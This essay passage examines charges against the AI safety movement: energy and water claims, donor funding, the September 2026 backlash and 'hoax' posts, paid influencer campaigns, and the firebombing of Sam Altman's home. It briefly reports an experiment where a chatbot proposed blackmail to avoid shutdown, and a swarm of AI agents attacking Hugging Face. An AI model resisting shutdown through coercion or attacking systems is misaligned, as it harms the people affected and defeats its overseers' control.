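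The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those for video and email, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expected them to use roughly 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, or just under 3%. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and projected a share of 6.7% to 12% by 2028. "Devastating" is too strong a word for 1.5% of the world's electricity, but few other uses are on course to double in six years.

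The effects are much larger where data centres are located. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024. One American power market serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of one year's $14.7 billion bill for reserving generating capacity to data centres, so residents there have reason to blame AI for their electricity bills.

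The exaggeration is worst for water use. American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023, by the Berkeley laboratory's estimate. That equals roughly 0.1% of what the country's public water systems withdraw. The power stations that supply the data centres used about twelve times as much, which is still a small part of national use. But a cluster of data centres in a dry county can still strain the local supply.

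Estimates of the water used to answer a single chatbot prompt vary even more. In 2024 The Washington Post and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that GPT-4 used about half a litre to write a 100-word email, a figure that has been widely repeated. In 2025 Google put the water use of a typical Gemini text prompt at 0.26 millilitres, about 2,000 times less. The two figures cover different models and tasks, and Google's leaves out the water that power stations use. Shaolei Ren, who worked on the Riverside estimate, criticised Google for that omission. Critics of the industry can fairly complain that outsiders have to guess at numbers the companies could publish.

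Ng also claims that obstructing data centres would hurt the environment. This is true where they replace older, less efficient server rooms, but much of the current construction is for AI work that nobody did before, and blocking an efficient data centre for that work may mean that none is built.

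## The charge of a paid conspiracy, and the backlash of September 2026

Ng accuses campaigners of picking whichever message works. Other critics go further and claim that a few rich donors have bought the whole movement and paid to create public fear of AI. By September 2026, the president of the United States was saying something similar.

### Who pays for the warnings

Rich donors do pay for much of the AI safety movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade they put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading elite institutions that existential risk deserved their attention. The money helped people get jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Dustin Moskovitz gives through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. One of the largest gifts came from Vitalik Buterin, who in 2021 gave the Future of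 Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper.

Some of the money now goes to people who make online videos. The Future of Life Institute started a programme for them in 2025, has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays established channels to carry its message because they reach far more people than its own. All the videos on its YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported a dozen or so creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of what they posted in that time dealt with AI's impact on society.

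Not everyone who took ControlAI's sponsorship money seems to share its fear of AI. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the opposing views seriously.

The worst exaggeration in the newspaper's account did not require a donor's money. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", because of a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This fits Ng's view that people gain attention by raising alarm better than it fits the charge that billionaires are paying for the alarm.

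### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that public distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase plays on "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's 1961 term for the alliance of generals and arms makers whose influence he feared. Fortune (2025) summarized Sacks's claim as a $1 billion plot by a shadow network of effective altruist billionaires. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors.

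Much of this is accurate. The main donors are few, and $1 billion is a believable total, since Buterin's gift alone would make up two-thirds of it at its paper value. But Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the alleged backers, lost his fortune when FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, so he can't have been funding anything three years later.

Sacks has much less evidence that the money changed public opinion. In August 2023, about two years before the Future of Life Institute began paying video makers, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. The pause letter and the extinction statement had come out that spring, so donors may have contributed to the rise, but people had also just spent months trying ChatGPT.

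The public's worries also fit poorly with Sacks's theory. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their possible concerns, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. If donors had manufactured the distrust, existential risk would presumably have ranked higher. Lichtenberg reports that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and that 77% of respondents in a later Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about rising electricity rates, a concern people can get from their own bills.

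Sacks is not a disinterested observer of other people's political money. He has since launched an AI super PAC of his own.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

A month before Sacks's post, a dispute had broken out over OpenAI's legal demands to nonprofits that opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Elon Musk was suing the company over the plan, and OpenAI suspected that he was secretly behind some of the nonprofits. To find out, it sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence. NBC News reported that seven of the nonprofits had received them.

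Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his house while he and his wife were having dinner. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him about everyone, including journalists and congressional offices, with whom he had discussed its restructuring. Both men denied that Musk was funding them.

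Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for Encode's work because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. Zeff (2025) reported in the TechCrunch article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Kwon and Sacks had both suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups told Zeff that these allegations were Silicon Valley's latest attempt to intimidate its critics.

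Kwon's question to Encode was fair, since a company in a lawsuit may want to know whether its opponent arranged a supposedly independent brief. But that hardly explains why OpenAI wanted messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Even a group with nothing to hide has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, which for an organisation with a handful of staff is a real penalty for criticising the company.

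### Paid, coordinated or insincere

Critics often show that advocates received money and then write as if they had shown a conspiracy. People can take money without coordinating, and those who coordinate may still believe what they say, so accusations of being paid, coordinating and being insincere each need their own evidence.

| Accusation | What would show it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
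| A donor paid for the warning | Grant records, tax filings, contracts, a sponsor's name on a video | Knowing the donor or agreeing with them |
| Several people coordinated their warnings | Instructions, shared drafts, payment for particular posts, matching phrases that they did not copy from a public source | Many people saying similar things after the same news |
| The speaker doesn't believe the warning | Private messages that contradict the public ones, or opinions that change when the money does | A salary or grant from people who agree with the speaker |

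The tobacco industry's internal papers are an example of strong evidence of insincerity. Lawsuits uncovered papers in which company scientists accepted that smoking caused cancer while their employers denied it in public, and a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo contained the words "Doubt is our product". Nobody seems to have produced similar evidence from an AI safety group.

A link between money and opinion can also be innocent, because donors look for people who already agree with them. A grant can pay for someone's work on AI risks without having caused their concern. Likewise, an investor who owns shares in AI companies and calls the fears overblown may have bought the shares because they already held that view.

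Similar wording is a slightly better clue to a paid campaign than funding is. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers opposing the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. The similarities are still only a hint, because political commentators constantly copy each other without being paid.

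### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself.

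The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread at 169 million views five days later. By 25 September it had 173 million, so nearly all of those views came in the first week. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about one million. These figures count how often a post appeared on a screen, so one person can account for many views, but that cannot explain a gap as large as 28 to 1 between Coxon and Leike.

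Lichtenberg's explanation is that Coxon spoke at a better moment. Opposition to data centres had already made AI companies unpopular, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Coxon's colleagues also backed him. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called the account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

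The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, tells a different story. He says that Coxon was not a programmer who took fright at his own work but a "long-time AGI doomer" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks) who joined the companies with his mind made up and chose his moment to leave. His evidence is as follows:

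- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he reportedly received a scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel admits that the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.
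- 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, has for years advised talented people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.
- Coxon told Time magazine that he hopes to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

If the records are right, Coxon received effective altruist money once, four years before he resigned. Goertzel cites a social circle and convenient timing, but no message, draft or instruction showing that anyone else planned the resignation. He also calls Coxon's fears "heartfelt". Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, which also suggests he was sincere, since someone willing to sell his opinions for $20,159 would have waited for the shares.

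Goertzel has a point about how much the resignation proves. If a researcher joins an AI company unconcerned and leaves terrified, something inside probably changed their mind, but one who was already terrified might have left saying much the same thing whatever they saw there. Coxon's background therefore makes his departure weaker evidence of new danger inside Anthropic. It doesn't weaken the statement by Hubinger, who was still working there, that the company had no plan.

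### From "psyop" to "hoax"

Sacks is one of the four technology investors who host the podcast All-In. He left his White House post after Trump's first year, but he co-chairs the president's science council, on which another host, David Friedberg, also sits. On 11 September the hosts spent much of their episode presenting the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign, Basu (2026) wrote in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*. A few days later, Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the hosts had suggested the reaction was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. "Psyop" is short for "psychological operation", a military term for messages meant to influence what an enemy thinks.

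The timing fits the theory, since the midterm elections were eight weeks away and cheap open models were taking business from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a news event in an election year always helps somebody. The conspiracy would also have to include Coxon, the colleagues who supported him, probably many of the 1,100 employees who had signed the July letter, and a Republican senator who said he was scared. None of them had an obvious reason to damage the industry's reputation just before an election on behalf of the others.

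On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked AI companies to slow down. He said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI agents prompted the essay's most specific warning. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet, and that without guardrails the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. This warning is more useful than most about AI because people will be able to judge by September 2027 whether such systems exist. Sam Altman agreed that weekend that pacing would be worth it and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk also endorsed it.

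President Trump answered on Monday with six posts on Truth Social. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and himself "the Hoax Buster". He also alleged "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, and called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

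Calling something a hoax implies that somebody knows it is false. Trump came closest to arguing for this by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). It is a good question, but it undercuts his ally Sacks, who had spent a year arguing that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it. If the rules would bankrupt the company, greed can't be why it asks for them, and the obvious remaining explanation is that Amodei believes what he says.

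Trump's comparisons don't help his case much either. He wrote that the fear of AI was "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam". The special counsel Robert Mueller found that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election, though he did not establish that Trump's campaign had conspired with Russia. Global warming is real, and nearly all climate scientists agree that people are causing it. AI researchers agree far less about the risk of extinction, so comparing the AI warnings to global warming makes them seem to have more scientific support than they do.

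However, Trump's supporters can infer from the comparisons which side to take. Basu lists AI "doomerism" among alleged hoaxes, alongside the Epstein files and the cost of living, and reports that people inside AI companies fear that warning about catastrophe will become a way to declare opposition to Trump. The White House encouraged that association by reposting a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

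### The attack on METR

A week after Trump's posts, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) extended the conspiracy charge to METR, whose measurements of AI progress both companies and critics use. It argued that AI safety was starting to resemble the "censorship industry", the foundation's name for groups that advised social media companies on disinformation. It also warned of a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts who use media pressure and friends in government to become the technology's overseers.

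The foundation pointed out that one AI safety researcher had been a fellow of the German Marshall Fund and had once advocated special restrictions on Trump's speech online. It said that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its income from the federal government. None of these views or affiliations is relevant to whether METR measures AI systems correctly.

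The charge does raise a sensible worry. Some proposals would legally require AI companies to host outside evaluators with real power, and the public should know who pays those evaluators and whether they depend on the companies they inspect. The foundation's description of METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator therefore deserves more attention than the rest of its list. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access to them. A legislator might reasonably want that rule written into law for all evaluators.

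### Who drove the backlash

By late September, safety advocates were making an accusation of their own. Johnston asked whether the attacks on them were honest scepticism or a coordinated campaign by the AI industry and its political allies. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, picked out dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated for a long time, and each rose sharply after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

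Johnston concluded that an overlapping web of accounts with political or commercial ties had produced or amplified much of the backlash. He named the White House, the All-In podcast, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and three advocacy groups that oppose strict AI rules: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Some active critics didn't fit the pattern. Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", have no known ties to the industry, and Jim Stewartson, who writes from the left, attacks safety fears as industry hype.

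The industry ties are the most solid part of Johnston's case. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and funds political advocacy, and readers of its posts should know that. But Johnston chose the keywords himself and picked accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so we can't tell from his figures what share of all the criticism came from people with a stake. If 1,000 accounts attacked safety advocates that month, and 40 of them had industry ties, 30 of those 40 might be among the 50 loudest. A study of those 50 would then find that 60% had ties, although 96% of all the critics had none.

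The sorting can also be wrong. A post that says existing law already makes companies pay for harm could be a lobbyist's talking point or a lawyer's considered opinion, and a researcher or an AI tool has to put both in the same category.

The jump in activity after 8 September is weak evidence of coordination because everyone with an opinion about AI safety had a reason to post it that week. Safety advocates also all posted at the same time, and Johnston wouldn't accept that as proof of a psyop. His statement that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets" is about right for funding, since both sides have rich backers, but the September study doesn't prove that either side was coordinated.

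Tyler Johnston has a stake in the answer. Model Republic, which published the study, is a project of The Midas Project, and he received OpenAI's subpoena a year earlier. He concedes more than most of the accounts he studied, acknowledging that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion.

### Paid posts on the industry's side

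Model Republic published much better evidence in November. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell reported that somebody had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. He found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Some attacked "AI doomers", and the most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" or that the administration was right about selling chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

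Dowdell examined the links, which usually sent readers first to a tracking address that recorded the influencer and the campaign, and then to the article. Many of the final addresses contained a tag naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. An old copy of the company's website code included terms offering influencers fees for "conversions" such as clicks and sign-ups. One influencer who had posted more than a hundred of these links also advertised Urban Legend to her followers as a way to become a paid influencer.

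Johnston lacked this kind of evidence in September. The shared tracking system shows that the posts belonged to organised campaigns, and the terms make payment very likely. It is less clear who the clients were. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by a senior adviser at Innovation Council Action, which has links to Sacks. This does not prove that Innovation Council Action paid for those campaigns, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

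Even here, nobody has shown that the people paid were insincere. An influencer paid per click to call Anthropic "woke" may have thought so already, just as a science presenter may think that ControlAI's subject deserves an episode. The important difference is that ControlAI told a newspaper which videos it had sponsored, while most of the Urban Legend posts gave readers no sign that anyone had paid for them. Those readers therefore lacked the information they needed to discount what they read.

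The paid campaigns don't account for the whole backlash either. Most of the roughly 8,000 tracked posts Dowdell found had nothing to do with AI, and the critics Johnston could not connect to the industry were presumably not paid for their posts.

### Trump's softer statements

Trump changed his tone within weeks. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

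He still did not support regulation. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The accord is voluntary, but by early December six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year.

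Someone who thinks AI needs a task force and careful management can't think the whole danger is invented. Trump could consistently say that he only ever called the robot takeover a hoax, not hacking or misuse. But his September posts also treated the campaign for guardrails as a conspiracy, and he now says he doesn't mind guardrails. The change may be partly due to the elections, or to advisers who had looked at what the newest models could do. He had also wavered in May, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough for it to consider checking advanced models before release. Trump weakened that plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected to a 90-day review.

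### Whether the accusations changed opinion

*Trump and AI* (2026), the survey closest to the "hoax" posts, polled 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September. Only 19% approved of how Trump was handling AI policy, and 52% disapproved. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% had no opinion on it. Asked whether safety or innovation mattered more in AI, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety. The margin of error is four points for the whole sample and larger for each party.

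The posts had evidently not won over most Republicans by then, though one or two days is very little time. Other polls reported in September and October found widespread worry about AI:

- The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought that AI could destroy humanity.
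- In a CBS News poll that month, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
- On 30 September Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share of people concerned about a possible threat to human survival at 73%, and support for independent safety standards at 86%.
- An AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as reported on 8 October by Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

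These figures don't show what effect the accusations had. None of the pollsters seems to have asked people whether they believed the "hoax" or "psyop" claims, and the polls used different questions, so their results don't establish a trend. Demand for rules was already high before the accusations. In October 2025, 80% of Americans told Gallup they wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, as noted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

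Coxon's thread and Trump's posts also came six days apart and would tend to move public concern in opposite directions. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests AI grew more in importance to the public in one week than in the whole previous year. A poll taken afterwards can't show whether the accusations kept concern from rising even higher or had no effect. A researcher could test this by showing Trump's posts to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone the same questions, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

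The accusers may also have focused on the wrong fear. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. A voter who decided that the threat of an AI takeover was a hoax could still want rules for AI because of the harm people might do with it.

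## The charge that warnings lead to violence or to tyranny

Some critics are more concerned with the effects of the warnings than with who funds them. They say that telling people AI may kill everyone drives unstable listeners to violence or frightens the public into accepting a world government.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Federal prosecutors say that at 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. They found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document, according to FBI agent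 Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026).

The document is the best evidence of a motive. Its first part, "Your Last Warning", has Moreno-Gama's name on it and says that he killed or tried to kill Altman. It lists names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, and says that if he is going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he has to set an example. The second part discusses "our impending extinction". The third is a letter to Altman, in case he survived. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

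He had also written about AI under his own name. A Substack newsletter carried six long posts between January and March. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes one of them, "A Eulogy for Man", which praises "The Warrior", who will die for his ideas and is "willing to kill too". Three days after the attack, the FBI said it still had work to do on the Substack material.

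California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The Associated Press also quoted the local US attorney, Craig Missakian, as saying the authorities would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. Missakian's full statement, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), was that they would do so only "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy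 or coerce officials.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, disputed this account, calling the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), though the judge at that first hearing found the defendant a danger to the public and kept him in custody. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Outside court, Ward told the Associated Press (2026) that the defendant had been publicly advocating "peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI and did not want to harm anyone.

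In June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they suspected he might have had help, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. A housekeeper had found a gun in his room two days after the attack. At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking that for now, Rodríguez (2026) reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

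### Who blamed whom

Within days of the attack, supporters of the industry blamed the "doomers". Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, wrote that they needed to look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. He also called the attack "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that such ideas "do have consequences" when people voice them publicly. Wright (2026) quotes both men in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*.

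Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the most careful version of the charge. She said apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" looking for a purpose "even without explicit calls for violence", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. She criticises the leaders for continually escalating their warnings and then denying any responsibility when a listener acts, but she doesn't accuse them of wanting violence.

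Altman at first suspected that a long New Yorker investigation of his honesty, published a few days earlier, had contributed to the attack. In a blog post on the day of the attack, he called the article "incendiary" and said he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He soon withdrew "incendiary", calling it a bad choice of word after a hard day. The article can't have started Moreno-Gama's alarm about AI, since his posts go back months before it. In his blog post, Altman also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and asked everyone to tone down both their rhetoric and their tactics. Although it was his house that was attacked, he reacted more mildly than Lehane or Krishnan.

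The safety groups condemned the attack and described what they knew of the accused. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence, and had no role in the organisation. In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator found this ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI banned him after the attack. Another moderator then began deleting his messages, which is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

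Stop AI, a more confrontational group, said he had joined its forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. It told him yes, and he stopped posting. So both groups had rules against violent talk and applied them. People often ask forum moderators odd questions, though a harsher critic might say that this one alone should have worried somebody.

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to stay inside after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to "murder people" at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. Stop AI warned the security teams of the big AI companies about him, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged*. PauseAI's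 American leader, Holly Elmore, says she had earlier expelled Kirchner because he wanted protests that broke the law.

### From a prediction to a firebomb

People who blame the doomers tend to mix different meanings of "incite". They may mean that a speaker called for violence, predicted a catastrophe, influenced someone who later turned violent, or is responsible for what that person did.

The document found in Moreno-Gama's possession calls for violence, if prosecutors describe it correctly. Neither PauseAI nor the Future of Life Institute has done anything similar. It would be untrue to say that Yudkowsky opposes all violence, because he wants governments to be ready to bomb illegal data centres as a last resort. But he is calling for states to use force under a treaty, much like a call for military action against a secret nuclear plant, and this gives private citizens no licence to attack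 anybody.

A prediction of catastrophe doesn't imply any particular action. To get from "AI will probably kill everyone" to "I should attack Sam Altman", a person also has to believe that the attack would make the catastrophe less likely, that no lawful method would work, and that murder is acceptable when the stakes are high enough. Yudkowsky and Soares instead conclude that governments should sign a treaty. It is therefore wrong to call such an attack the "logical outcome" of their book.

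The prediction may still make violence feel natural. A commenter in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a discussion on LessWrong, wrote that the natural response to "these people are going to kill you" is at least protest and "really has no upper bound". The commenter thought polite advocates sound as if they don't believe their own warnings.

The expected-value calculations common in the movement add to the problem. By Gowers's arithmetic, somebody who thought killing an executive would cut the probability of extinction by 0.001% would count about 80,000 lives saved against one taken. Most safety advocates would answer that the attack wouldn't lower the risk, because OpenAI would appoint a new chief executive, its competitors would carry on, and politicians would treat peaceful campaigners as terrorists. That answer is convincing, but it depends on the facts of the case, and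 people who are planning violence are bad at judging such facts. A flat rule against violence is much safer than a calculation, and a movement that relies heavily on expected values has a special reason to insist on the rule.

If Moreno-Gama wrote what prosecutors say he wrote, fear of extinction very probably shaped his choice of target. It is much less clear that he would have hurt nobody without that fear. If his lawyer is right about psychosis, it may have centered on whatever frightened him at the time.

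Believing that AI might destroy humanity rarely leads to violence. Most Americans see some risk of it, but critics point to only two dangerous people. Anger about AI can also turn violent without any talk of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers". A Princeton group has recorded at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres.

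The journalist Robert Wright explains the influences differently. He argues that frightened people also see rich investors blocking regulation, and he points to the $50 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave to a super PAC that opposes it. He sees no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments contributed more than the perception that such arguments can't get a fair hearing. But the document provides some reason, since one part of it is about extinction and nothing prosecutors have quoted from it mentions lobbying. Wright's account gets partial support from a complaint in "A Eulogy for Man" that "a few insecure men at the top" had already made the choice for everyone.

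Wright says it is obvious that people are not morally responsible for violence their words provoke if they neither advocated it nor meant to encourage it. This is too generous. A speaker who knows that a particular listener is close to violence and keeps provoking him deserves some of the blame. Blame depends on what speakers could have foreseen and what they did about it. On the known facts, PauseAI had one ambiguous message and responded with a warning. Anyone who addresses millions of people can foresee that a few of them will be unstable, but this is equally true of anyone who writes about abortion, immigration or war.

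Some advocates accept that they have a duty to help prevent violence. Agustín Covarrubias, whose nonprofit Kairos encourages people to work on the risks of AI, thinks it wrong to blame the safety community for the attack. But Covarrubias also said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy machines, and says that ignoring their concerns can breed resentment.

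PauseAI argues that peaceful movements prevent violence by giving frightened people something useful to do. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* presents its campaigning in a similar way. The claim is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and the two known cases don't support it. Both men had access to peaceful groups, and if the allegations are true, that did not stop them. A movement also can't identify the people it calmed down, because they did nothing that anyone would report.

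PauseAI has also broken with Elmore's PauseAI US, partly because it considers attacks on people's character incompatible with "our fundamental commitment to nonviolence". Several commenters on LessWrong thought this absurd, since a movement has to be able to say that an executive is dishonest. They have a point, because if someone calls Altman a liar, he can answer the accusation and readers can check it. Treating the accusation as a form of violence also makes real calls to violence harder to recognize.

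### What counts as incitement in American law

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked about revenge at a rally. Under the test the Court set, the government may punish someone for urging others to break the law only if the speaker means to cause a crime right away and the words are likely to cause one, so speech that only approves of violence in general or only frightens people is legal.

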